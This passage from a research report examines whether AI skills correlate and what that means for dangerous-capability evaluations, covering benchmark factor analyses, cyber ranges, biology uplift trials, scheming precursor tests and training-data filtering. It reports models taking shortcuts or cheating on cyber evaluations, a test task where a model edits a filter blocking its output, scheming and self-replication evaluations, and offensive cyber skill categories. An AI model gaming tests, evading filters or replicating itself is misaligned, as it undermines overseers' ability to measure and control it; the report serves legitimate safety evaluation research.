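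Hardy and colleagues compared one factor with several more directly, using models' answers to individual questions from six benchmarks. They tested six possible structures on random samples of questions, measuring how well each reproduced the correlations and how well it distinguished correct from wrong answers in data held back from the analysis, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A single factor scored 0.90 on held-back answers, while a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark scored 0.95. Six unrelated factors also scored 0.95 but reproduced the correlations worst. When the researchers also allowed the benchmark factors to correlate with each other, the fit to the correlations improved slightly, but the score on held-back answers fell to 0.77, a sign that the more flexible model was fitting noise. The analysis supports a strong general factor with smaller but real benchmark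 factors, much like the three-part model in the previous section.

Larger models did much better on the general factor. Size gave them a substantial further advantage on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, but had little effect on the factors for the other five benchmarks. Making a model larger therefore seems to add some knowledge on top of the general improvement.

Correlations between subjects can vary widely even within one exam. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 4,272 models' answers to 13,232 questions in 56 subjects of MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam. The median correlation between two subjects was 0.916, but the lowest was 0.489. By the earlier formula, predicting a model's score in one subject from its score in another leaves an error of 0.40 spreads for the typical pair and 0.87 for the least correlated pair. The high median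 may partly reflect the format, since every question has four options and a model that handles such questions badly will lose marks in all subjects.

### Why researchers count different numbers of factors

The studies differ in almost every choice that affects the count:

| Study | Models or settings | Tests | How the number was chosen | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | A balance of fit and simplicity | 3 |
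| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | Comparison of proposed structures | 2, one of them general |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 tasks | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 tasks | Kaiser's rule and a threshold of 85% of the variance | 8 |
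| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | Questions from 6 benchmarks | Comparison of six structures | 7, one of them general |

A factor can appear only if several tests share it. Burnell and colleagues found a factor for next-word prediction because they included four tests of it, and the recent leaderboards include no such tests. Zhu left the only image benchmark out of the main analysis because too few models had scores on it. Even if Zhu had kept it, one test could not have produced a vision factor, and any special skill with images would have counted as a peculiarity of that test.

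The correlations also depend on which models are included. Mixing old and new models raises all of them, for the reason given in the previous section, and adjusting for release date, as Zhu did, removes part of this effect. The large samples contain many near-copies. About 98% of the models in Xie and colleagues' data are community versions of a fairly small number of base models, and half of those with a recorded size have around 7 billion parameters. The Open LLM Leaderboard supplied the data for Kearns, for Ilić and Gignac, for Hardy and colleagues, and for Xie and colleagues, and part of the table for Ruan and colleagues, so these five findings that skills correlate positively are not independent.

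Averaging over questions has an especially large effect on correlations. If two benchmarks have 100 questions each, and success on any two questions correlates at only 0.20, the average scores on the two benchmarks will correlate at 0.96, because averaging removes whatever is particular to each question. Some of that is luck, but some may be a real skill or a real gap in skill. Benchmarks can therefore correlate highly even when single tasks correlate quite weakly, and a real attack may depend on a single task. Averages can also hide larger differences. The leaderboard normally gives one score for the 19 tasks that Kearns analysed separately.

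The number of factors can rise or fall with the rule used to choose it. Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue greater than 1. It would keep about 18 factors from a table of random numbers with 60 rows and 44 columns, so on its own it is very lenient with a sample like that of Maimon and colleagues. Their stability checks are better evidence that the eight factors are more than noise. Their threshold of 85% of the variance also favours a higher count, because a dominant factor that explained 75% would not be enough.

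Parallel analysis errs in the other direction and can miss the factors that evaluators care about. The previous section's example had a general factor with 75% of the variance and a domain factor with 15%. If four of twelve benchmarks shared such a domain factor, its eigenvalue would be at most 0.70. Parallel analysis as Zhu applied it would not count this factor, however many models there were. But in that example, testing inside the domain lowered the smallest possible error from 0.50 to 0.32. So even when parallel analysis correctly finds one factor by this rule, there may still be domain factors that would matter a great deal in a safety assessment.

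Some of the disagreement comes from rotation and is mostly about wording. Maimon and colleagues required their eight factors to be uncorrelated and rotated them so that each task loaded mainly on a few. As in the cyber and biology example, this can spread a general factor across the others, leaving none that looks dominant. Zhu and Burnell and colleagues allowed factors to correlate. In Zhu's three-factor solution, two of the three pairs of factors correlated at 0.67 and 0.72, so the factors had a lot in common.

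A large shared factor appears in nearly every sample, and smaller ones improve predictions in the studies that tested this. There is no good evidence for a particular number of smaller factors, because the number depends on the tests and on the rule used to choose how many to keep.

### What a dominant factor implies for dangerous skills

None of the test sets in the table above includes attacking a network or growing a virus. The closest in Zhu's set is Terminal-Bench, in which models carry out difficult tasks through a command line. MMLU has exam questions on computer security and virology, but someone can pass a virology exam without being able to do the laboratory work. These studies therefore do not show how strongly the dangerous skills load on the general factor.

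If dangerous skills behave like the skills in ordinary benchmarks, loadings on those benchmarks give a rough idea of what to expect. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* gives 0.76 as the lower limit for loadings. At that loading, the general factor would explain 58% of the variance in a skill. An evaluator who knew a model's general ability exactly would still predict that skill with a typical error of 0.65 standard deviations.

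New kinds of test may correlate much less with existing benchmarks. The same paper tested up to ten models on a set of visual puzzles called Raven's matrices, and their scores correlated at only 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.7, so this is only weak evidence. But the combined score on the paper's three tests, including the matrices, correlated at 0.86 with the same average, so it would not have shown that the matrices results were so different.

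A dominant factor makes inability arguments harder to make for the most capable models. If a model leads on general benchmarks, the best guess before any dangerous-capability test is that it is also among the best at cyberattack and biology. A low score on a few cyber tasks would then be surprising, and before concluding that the model lacks the skill, evaluators should check whether it refused the tasks or whether they failed to bring out its full ability. For a weak model, a dominant factor supports the inability argument, because low general scores are evidence of weak dangerous skills even without a specialised test.

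Rankings near the top are also less reliable than the overall pattern suggests. Hardy and colleagues ranked models by their estimated general factor and compared that ranking with the leaderboard's own. The two agreed well overall, and about 90% of the leading models stayed in the top tenth, but only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Developers and governments mostly have to make decisions about models in that top group.

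Even a perfect correlation between two skills would not show the level at which either becomes dangerous. A correlation measures how models compare with one another, so it stays the same if every model improves by the same amount. Two skills could correlate at 1 across all existing models while every model was harmless at both, or while even the weakest was already dangerous at one of them. To judge safety from a general score, evaluators have to test some models on the dangerous skill itself and find which general score corresponds to the capability threshold.

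If dangerous skills load on the general factor as ordinary benchmarks do, tasks within a dangerous domain should correlate at roughly 0.75 or more. The correlation assumption requires a correlation close to 1. The domain factor determines whether the correlation is that high or closer to 0.75. To measure that factor, researchers need several tests of the same domain on the same models.

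## How well skills correlate within cyber, biology and other dangerous domains

The best evidence on how well skills correlate within a dangerous domain comes from tests of cyberattack skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has given many of the same models both short tests of single skills and long simulated attacks, so we can check whether scores on the short tests predicted performance in the long attacks. There is much less evidence for other domains.

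If a model does well on short, easy-to-run tests but badly on realistic ones, the short tests gave a false alarm, which wastes time and money. An inability argument reaches the wrong conclusion in the opposite case, when a model fails the short tests but can still do the dangerous thing.

### The skills that make up cyberattack

Irregular, a company that tests the security skills of AI models, divides cyberattack into five main skills. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, last updated in April 2025, rests on expert judgement and not on test scores, so it doesn't show whether the five rise and fall together. It does show how much of the domain a set of tests leaves out:

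| Skill | Example | Coverage in AISI's published tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Working out how a target's network fits together | The simulated attacks include it, but only from inside the network |
| Writing tools and malware | Building a program that records keystrokes | AISI lists malware development among the skills it tests |
| Using tools | Moving between machines with stolen passwords | The simulated attacks need it |
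| Operational security | Avoiding detection and leaving no traces | The simulated attacks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms |
| Getting in | Finding and exploiting flaws, or tricking staff with fake emails | Single-skill tests cover flaws, and the simulated attacks start after the attacker has got in |

Irregular separates these skills from the settings where an attacker uses them, such as mobile phones or industrial control systems (the computers that run power stations and factories). It calls these settings "domains", a narrower use of the word than this report's. The same skill can differ greatly between settings. For example, reconnaissance from outside a company has little in common with reconnaissance by someone who already controls one of its machines.

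The taxonomy leaves out two abilities that attackers clearly need. Irregular thinks coding skill probably correlates strongly with cyber skill in AI systems, but omits coding because other evaluators already test it. It also omits planning and coordination because they are not specific to cyber, even though weakness in them often holds models back.

### Single-skill challenges and simulated networks

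AISI's short tests are mostly capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text, the flag. They range from tasks for people with no security training to tasks that normally require ten years' experience. The long tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack step by step. "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. A full takeover needs 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" imitates an industrial control system and has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

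Success on the hardest challenges came about a year before success on the ranges. No model completed an expert-level challenge before April 2025. Later that year, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described an earlier range with nine flags. Models increasingly found the easiest of the first three flags but rarely found the other two. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the Anthropic model, tested in April 2026, solved 73% of expert-level challenges and became the first to finish the corporate range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

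Part of this delay may arise because the model has to pass many steps in a row. If it passes each of 32 steps with probability p and cannot retry, it finishes with probability p<sup>32</sup>. It needs a p of 96.3% to finish 30% of the time and 98.4% to finish 60% of the time. A small gain in reliability, which would hardly change the score on a short challenge, can therefore double the completion rate without any new skill. These figures are only a rough guide, since real steps differ in difficulty and models do retry, but they explain how two tests can rank models in the same order even when scores on one poorly predict success rates on the other.

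Mythos Preview did not finish the industrial-control range in April because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. AISI warned that the attempt therefore revealed little about the model's skill with industrial equipment, so it is little evidence that industrial control is a separate domain in which the model was weak. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, finished the corporate range in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. No model had finished the industrial range before.

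These results fit the view that both ranges test one domain. In April the model got stuck in a part of the network like those in the corporate range, and the newer checkpoint did better on both ranges. But the results would look the same if industrial-control skill were largely separate and the model already had enough of it in April, but couldn't show it because it got stuck in the IT stage. Evaluators could tell the two explanations apart by starting several models directly in the industrial part and checking whether they rank in the same order as on the corporate range. The samples are also tiny. A result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate from 7% to 65%, and 6 in 10 with one from 26% to 88%.

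By May the challenges could no longer separate the best models. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest ones, which take an expert more than eight hours, on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six, and the sixth too once AISI removed a cap on how much text the model could process. On the corporate range, GPT-5.5 finished 3 times in 10 and Mythos Preview 6 times in 10. That gap may be due to chance, but the challenges could not have revealed even a large difference between the models. When all models score close to 100%, their scores vary too little to show a correlation with anything else.

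Scores of zero cause the same difficulty. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes PACEbench, a set of attack tasks in which every agent failed to get past a web application firewall, a filter that blocks suspicious traffic. Capture-the-flag collections do not include this kind of task. Because every agent failed, we can't tell from these results whether the models that are best at other attacks will be the first to succeed at this one.

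### Where the short tests mispredicted

A more direct test of the correlation assumption came in July 2026, when AISI compared two Chinese models with public weights to earlier closed models. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 single-skill tasks, at all four difficulty levels. If those tasks predicted the ranges well, the two models should have got about equally far on the corporate range. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with the older Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell back more, matching Opus 4.5 on the single-skill tasks but getting less far on the corporate range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best cyber models even at release.

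AISI cannot say why the models stalled. The models may have lacked the cyber skill for a particular step or been unable to keep a long plan going. If planning was the problem, cyber skills could still correlate closely with one another, and the gap would come from planning ability, which Irregular leaves out of its taxonomy. That would fit the second component in Epoch AI's benchmark data, which separated models by their skill at long tasks with software tools.

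Alternatively, the developers may have trained these models on tasks resembling the challenges. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures how well AI systems work on their own, points out that developers can train a model on anything a computer can grade. Capture-the-flag challenges are ideal for this. Such training would raise the challenge scores more than the range scores, though there is no direct evidence that it happened here. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them, and it made no special effort to bring out the open models' best performance.

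For both models, the short tests suggested more skill than the ranges confirmed, which is the safer error. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a partial example of the dangerous error, in which short tests suggest too little skill. AISI tested it in July 2026 with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They used ExploitBench, in which a model must write working exploits for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Yet Kimi K3 finished the corporate range once in ten attempts.

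| Model | Short tests | Average step reached on the corporate range (of 32) | Attempts that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Opus 4.6 on AISI's tasks, 24% on ExploitBench | 11 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Level with GLM-5.2 on AISI's tasks | 16 | None |
| Kimi K3 | 32% on ExploitBench, no full exploits | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview (April) | 73% of AISI's expert-level challenges | 22 | 3 of 10 |
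| Best US models (July) | Full exploits for 20 of 41 flaws | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the most reliable |

GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and the best US models ranked in the same order on ExploitBench as on the range, so the correlation between the two tests is probably high. But a developer would have been wrong to conclude that a model with no full exploits in 41 tries could not take over a network. On the range, such a model took over a small network with weak defences and a route that its builders had left open on purpose. The attack presumably did not need a browser exploit.

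CAISI's overall cyber score for Kimi K3 relies on the correlation assumption. The score normally combines many tasks from several areas of cyber, but for Kimi K3 it comes only from ExploitBench, which tests browser exploits, so CAISI gives it a wider margin of error. That margin is right only if skill at browser exploits correlates with other cyber skills in Kimi K3 as it does in the models used to build the scale.

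Short tests can also measure something other than the skill they are named for. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) traced the steps that six models took in four public collections of challenges, and separated genuine solutions from shortcuts. In the InterCode collection, the typical model got the flag in 79% of runs, but only 64% of those flags came from genuine solutions. In Cybench, a harder collection, models got the flag in 36% of runs, and 62% of those flags were genuine. Overall, fewer than half of the shortcut solutions reached the stage of exploiting a weakness. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Cheating makes high scores less convincing and weakens any correlation between scores and skill in real attacks, where the same shortcuts may not exist.

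A model can be much better at one cyber skill than at a closely related one. The survey cites an early result in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of known flaws when given a description of each, and 7% without the descriptions. The result is old, but Irregular's taxonomy puts finding a flaw and exploiting it under the same heading, and an evaluator who tested only one of these skills would have badly misjudged the other.

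### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers several biology skills. The best models reached expert level on them at different times:

| Skill | Result | When |
|---|---|---|
| Answering open-ended biology questions | Better than PhD-level experts, who scored 38% | Early 2024 |
| Solving problems with experiments, from text | Better than experts, who scored 44% | Mid-2024 |
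| Writing laboratory protocols | First instructions that would work | Late 2024 |
| Solving problems with experiments, from images | Better than experts | Mid-2025 |
| Designing a plasmid from start to finish | Still unreliable | Late 2025 |

A plasmid is a circular piece of DNA that biologists use to alter cells. By late 2025 models could find the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid in online databases, even without being told which ones to look for, but they often failed to join them in the right order. The same generation of models scored almost 90% higher than human experts on questions about failed experiments. An evaluator who tested only plasmid design would have badly underestimated the models' skill in biology.

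The first four skills appeared over about eighteen months, so the earlier ones gave some warning of the later ones. But AISI published the best score at each date, which isn't enough to calculate how strongly the skills correlate across models.

A model that does well on written tests may not help someone in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices laboratory work, some with the help of language models and some with only the internet. Of those with a model, 5.2% completed the work, compared with 6.6% of those without. If the two groups were about the same size, that is four people and five people respectively. With so few successes, the true completion rate with a model could be anywhere from about a fifth of the internet-only rate to nearly three times it.

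The trial measured what people achieved with models from mid-2025, so it does not show that models are worse at biology than their test scores suggest. A novice may ask the wrong question, fail to recognise a good answer or handle the samples badly, and none of this lowers the model's own skill. The trial therefore cannot confirm or refute the correlation assumption for biology. It does show that evaluators should not use a model's question-and-answer scores to judge how much it helps a beginner.

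AISI's own studies with people were more positive. Non-experts who used a leading model to write a protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable one compared with those who had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). Writing a protocol is work on paper, so this result does not conflict with the trial. AISI also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model, and that those who consulted it more tended to do better. That pattern is weak evidence that the model caused their success, because more diligent people may have consulted it more.

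Results with human users can go out of date quickly. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the US research organisation RAND, describes a cyber study in which people had eight hours and chatbots from August 2025. The harder challenges were very difficult for both novices and technical users. RAND now finds that people with no security expertise can solve all of these challenges by handing them to an AI agent. Biology may not change as fast, because an agent can do nearly all the work in cyber, while someone still has to do the physical work in a laboratory. Even so, the trial's result should not be applied to the models of late 2026.

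### When simpler skills failed to predict scheming

In *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, checked its own predictions. In May 2024 it had built tests of two simpler skills that it expected scheming to require. The first was reasoning about oneself. For example, a model might have to write an email containing a certain word, notice that a filter was blocking its output, and remove the word from the filter's list. The second was keeping track of what someone else knows. In one task, the model orders supplies for a party where parents will learn their baby's sex, and must keep the doctor's result from the user. In December 2024, Apollo published tests of scheming itself, in which a model has a goal that conflicts with what its developers want.

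Apollo then ran 22 models on both sets, 100 times per test, and compared the scores with a published index of general ability. Precursor scores correlated with the index at 0.816. Scheming scores correlated at only 0.412, which was not statistically significant with so few models. If general ability were the only thing the two sets had in common, they would correlate with each other at 0.816 × 0.412, or 0.34, and precursor scores would explain about 11% of the variation in scheming scores. Apollo reports that the actual share was low, and judges the predictions clearly too unreliable for high-stakes decisions.

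It also looked for a pair of warning thresholds such that no model below the first on the precursor tests would be above the second on scheming. Most pairs that missed few models were close to useless, for instance because hardly any model scored high enough on scheming to be missed. Predictions were best for the easy versions of the tests, which included hints. The hard versions were unhelpful or misleading. They often depended on one unexpected insight, such as realizing that something might be altering the model's output, and even very capable models scored zero without it. This is the dangerous kind of error, because an evaluator could take a zero as proof that a model was far from being able to scheme.

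This is stronger evidence against these particular tests than against correlation between the skills. Apollo acknowledges that its scheming tests partly measure whether a model is inclined to scheme. A very capable model trained to be honest would do well on the precursors and score low on scheming, so the prediction would fail even if the underlying skills correlated perfectly. Apollo recommends testing the dangerous skill directly wherever possible.

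### Computer use, AI research and self-replication

METR measures a model by its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long a human professional takes. In the curve METR fits to its main set of software and research tasks, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. As of March 2025, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, science questions and competition mathematics. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involved using websites and desktop programs the way a person does.

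On one of these computer-use benchmarks, 75% of failures were traced to inaccurate mouse clicks. Clicking can therefore be a bottleneck skill, because a model could program very well and still fail a task if it could not press a button. But the short horizons were doubling about as fast as the long ones, roughly two years behind, and models have improved a great deal since. This kind of weakness is therefore a poor basis for an inability argument that has to last.

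Cyber and software skills have also grown at similar rates. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could do with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, close to the 4.2 months it calculated from METR's software data. As with leaderboards that mix old and new models, this shared growth does not show how closely the two skills correlate among models released at the same time. METR's comparison did not include benchmarks of dangerous skills, though METR listed a cyber and a biology benchmark as possible future work. Lyptus Research has since applied METR's method to cyber. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports Lyptus's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex could do tasks about three hours long with 50% success.

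For AI research, METR's main set is the closest thing to a domain test, but it combines research tasks and ordinary software work into a single number. At least one result suggests that such tasks may not belong together. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the success of OpenAI's o1 model was not significantly related to a job's price. Yet the work looked similar to that in METR's other software tests, where longer tasks were clearly harder. A lead researcher on METR's original paper wrote in January 2026 that he still did not know why. METR also notes that how fast AI takes over AI research will depend on the last skills models acquire, and an average over many tasks gives little information about those.

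Self-replication has a similar gap between early and late stages. AISI's tests cover obtaining a model's weights, getting computers, copying the model onto them and keeping it running there. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. The five leading models did best at getting money and computers and worst at copying themselves and keeping the copies running. All five had roughly this profile, which would be expected if the later stages were simply harder. This pattern is compatible with either a strong or a weak correlation between the stages.

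### How the domains compare

The correlation assumption has the strongest support in cyber. Short tests have generally ranked models in the same order as the simulated attacks, with errors of a few steps out of 32 and larger errors for some models with public weights. This has been shown for finding flaws, exploiting them and moving through undefended networks, but not for avoiding detection or deceiving staff. A real attack on a well-run company would probably need at least one of those last two skills.

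Biology comes next, some way behind. Evaluators have tested several biology skills and all have improved, but at different times, and these studies don't report how strongly the skills correlate across models. AI research and self-replication rank lower still, because the results are mostly trends and averages that would look much the same whether or not the skills were closely related. Scheming ranks last. Apollo made the only direct attempt among these studies to predict results on one set of scheming tests from another, and the prediction mostly failed.

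We can't place manipulation in this order. AISI reports that models have become more persuasive, but none of these studies gave the same models several different tests of manipulation. We don't know whether a model that is good at changing a stranger's mind about politics in one conversation is also good at winning a colleague's trust over several months. Until someone tests the same models on both, a poor score on political persuasion is not evidence about a model's ability to win trust.

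## Whether dangerous skills can be separated from general ability

If dangerous skills closely follow general ability, evaluators can use ordinary benchmark scores to estimate the skills they did not test. But the same link makes it hard for developers to build a model that excels at most things and is useless for making a bioweapon.

Suppose a model's general ability is two standard deviations above average. If biology skill correlates with general ability at 0.50, the best guess is that the model is one standard deviation above average in biology, with a typical error of 0.87. About one such model in eight would be average or worse at biology. If the correlation is 0.875, the best guess rises to 1.75 standard deviations and the typical error falls to 0.48. Evaluators can then estimate biology skill much more accurately, but only about one such model in 7,000 would be average or worse at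 it.

These odds apply to a developer who doesn't try to control which skills a model learns. Finding out whether a developer could keep a whole subject out of a model requires deliberately changing the model's training and measuring which scores change.

### Hazardous knowledge rises with general ability

The correlation of 0.875 is a real result, though an old one. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compared the general ability of 26 chat models with their scores on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). This is a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. They measured general ability by the first principal component of twelve ordinary benchmarks. It correlated at 0.875 with hazardous knowledge in biology, 0.860 in cyber and 0.811 in chemistry. (The published figures are negative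 because the researchers reversed the WMDP scores, so that a higher score meant a safer model.)

The first component of the twelve ordinary benchmarks explained 70.8% of their variance, so a typical benchmark correlated with it at about √0.708, or 0.84. Hazardous knowledge was therefore about as closely tied to general ability as commonsense puzzles and school mathematics were. The correlations for the ordinary benchmarks were slightly inflated, because those benchmarks helped to define the component. The leaderboard studies left open whether dangerous skills load on the general factor as ordinary ones do, but in 2024 hazardous knowledge seems to have done so.

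However, the sample ranged from a model with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of the time, and such a wide range raises the correlations, as it does on the leaderboards. If the variance in general ability were only a quarter as large, as in the earlier example of leading models, the correlation of 0.875 would fall to about 0.67. WMDP also tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, as many of the ordinary benchmarks do, so some of the correlation may come from skill at that format.

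Newer models show a similar pattern in biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported significant gains over the model's predecessor, Opus 4.8, on automated chemical and biological tests. Opus 5 was also substantially better across general benchmarks. Two models are too few to establish a correlation, but this comparison gives no evidence that dangerous biology skills lag behind other skills.

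### Cyber skill without cyber training

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it attributed the model's cyber skills to general training. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these skills, which were "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". The same improvements made the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws.

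Mythos Preview turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times, while the previous model, Opus 4.6, did so only twice in several hundred attempts at the same task. In about 7,000 runs on open-source programs, Mythos Preview took full control of a program's execution in ten, while Opus 4.6 never did.

This is good evidence that a developer can get strong cyber skills without aiming for them, but weaker evidence about what produced them. Outsiders can't inspect the training data, and the word "explicitly" allows for a good deal of relevant practice. Training a model to write and repair software exposes it to many bugs, and public text about programming includes accounts of how people have exploited them. Anthropic also did not publish a comparison with a version of Mythos Preview that had less training in code, which would have tested the explanation directly.

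Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 offer a better comparison. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company intentionally avoided training either model on cyber tasks. If cyber skill depended on such training, Opus 5 should have improved little. The results below come from the system card, which also covers Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
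| ExploitBench, full exploits of browser flaws | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| OSS-Fuzz, share of targets where the model caused at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets where it took full control | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox, working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| CyScenarioBench, attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Anthropic's version of OSS-Fuzz tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in open-source software. CyScenarioBench, built by Irregular, simulates multi-stage attacks with active defenders and staff who vary in how careful they are. Opus 5 improved on every test. Its gain was smallest on CyScenarioBench, so general training may help less with carrying out a whole operation than with writing an exploit. However, the tests use different scales, and the gains can't be properly compared without a common one.

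Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws and did about as well or better on many general tests, but it was well behind at turning flaws into exploits. Leaving cyber training out of Opus 5 could explain this gap. But by Anthropic's account, Mythos Preview had no explicit cyber training either, and it was already far ahead of earlier models at exploitation. The Mythos models may instead be stronger in some way that matters for exploits and that general benchmarks measure poorly. The gap has lasted, with Anthropic reporting in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of the company's cyber tests.

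Even if restraint did limit exploitation, it would not be safe to assume that Opus 5 cannot carry out attacks. AISI tested early versions of the model, and Anthropic reports its findings. Opus 5 took over the simulated corporate network in 8 of 10 attempts, which AISI considered comparable to the Mythos models. On a newer range with some basic defences, its best attempt reached step 22 of 23, one further than any previous model, although it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. Its weakness in writing browser exploits did not limit these attacks.

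Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. The public evidence showed a clear lead for Mythos Preview in developing exploits but not in finding flaws, because companies were also spending far more on the search, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of software.

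Epoch's figures do not establish where the skill came from. If it came entirely from general ability, Mythos Preview should have been about as far ahead on a general index as on the cyber one. A large difference between the two leads would suggest something specific to cyber, either in the training or in how exploit-writing depends on other skills. Finding and exploiting flaws improved unevenly, which suggests that one number for general ability can't explain everything.

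Anthropic has also tried more actively to limit cyber skill. ITPro quotes the company as saying it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" while training Opus 4.7. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi's commentary on that model's system card, summarises its cyber skill as similar to Opus 4.6's and its overall capabilities as ahead. So general ability seems to have risen once at the frontier without a matching rise in cyber skill. It is hard to tell whether the experiment was the cause, since Anthropic published no version of Opus 4.7 trained without it, and a small general improvement might not have raised the cyber scores much anyway. If the experiment had an effect, it did not carry far into later models, as the Firefox results for Opus 5 show.

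### Keeping dangerous material out of training

A model that isn't trained on cyber tasks can still learn about security from ordinary text. A developer can go further and remove the relevant text from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative experiment on this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and removed documents related to dangerous biology from the training data of some of them.

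The filter worked as follows:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology.
2. Software searched the training data for those terms. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two and stayed in without further checks.
3. In the strong version, the researchers removed all the other documents.
4. In the weak version, they did the same for most of the training. In the final stage, which used 50 billion tokens of higher-quality and specialised text, a small classifier first read the flagged documents and returned the harmless ones.

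The strong filter removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage and 9.4% from the final one. The weak filter removed 5.0% from the final stage. The classifier required less than 1% of the computing power used for training, so compute is not a major obstacle.

The researchers tested the models on the biology questions in WMDP, where guessing would give 25%. Their unfiltered model scored about 50%. The filtered models scored low, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. Ren and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.875 between scores on these same questions and general ability. That correlation existed because nearly all developers trained on text that taught both. A developer who changes the data can therefore reduce a skill without reducing general ability, even if the two are closely correlated across ordinary models.

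O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models further on text about biological threats. The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning it after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within several hundred steps, so filtering lasted more than ten times as long.

It is less certain how far this result extends to a real safety case. The attack used about 0.05% as much text as the original training, and a group with more text and computing power could teach the model the subject from scratch. The models were also small, and the researchers say they were not meant to compete with the best models of their size. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from the chemistry and general biology that remained, but we cannot measure how much by experimenting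 on a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

Another difficulty is that the filter's key terms came from documents that WMDP's makers had collected, and the researchers measured success with WMDP questions, so the filter targeted material resembling the test. If it missed documents that described another route to a dangerous organism in different vocabulary, the model could score low and still have that knowledge. In an ordinary model, a low score on these questions is probably a fair sign of weak knowledge of related topics. After filtering, it may be a weaker sign, because the filter can break the correlation between topics within the domain as well as the one between the domain and general ability. Evaluators of a filtered model would need questions that the filter's designers had not seen.

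The finding of no general loss also applies only to abilities unrelated to the dangerous ones. A list that includes words such as "pathogen" will also match some ordinary medical text. Doctors and vaccine researchers may therefore lose useful help in the same domain as the dangerous skills, even if the model performs normally on law or mathematics.

### Removing knowledge after training

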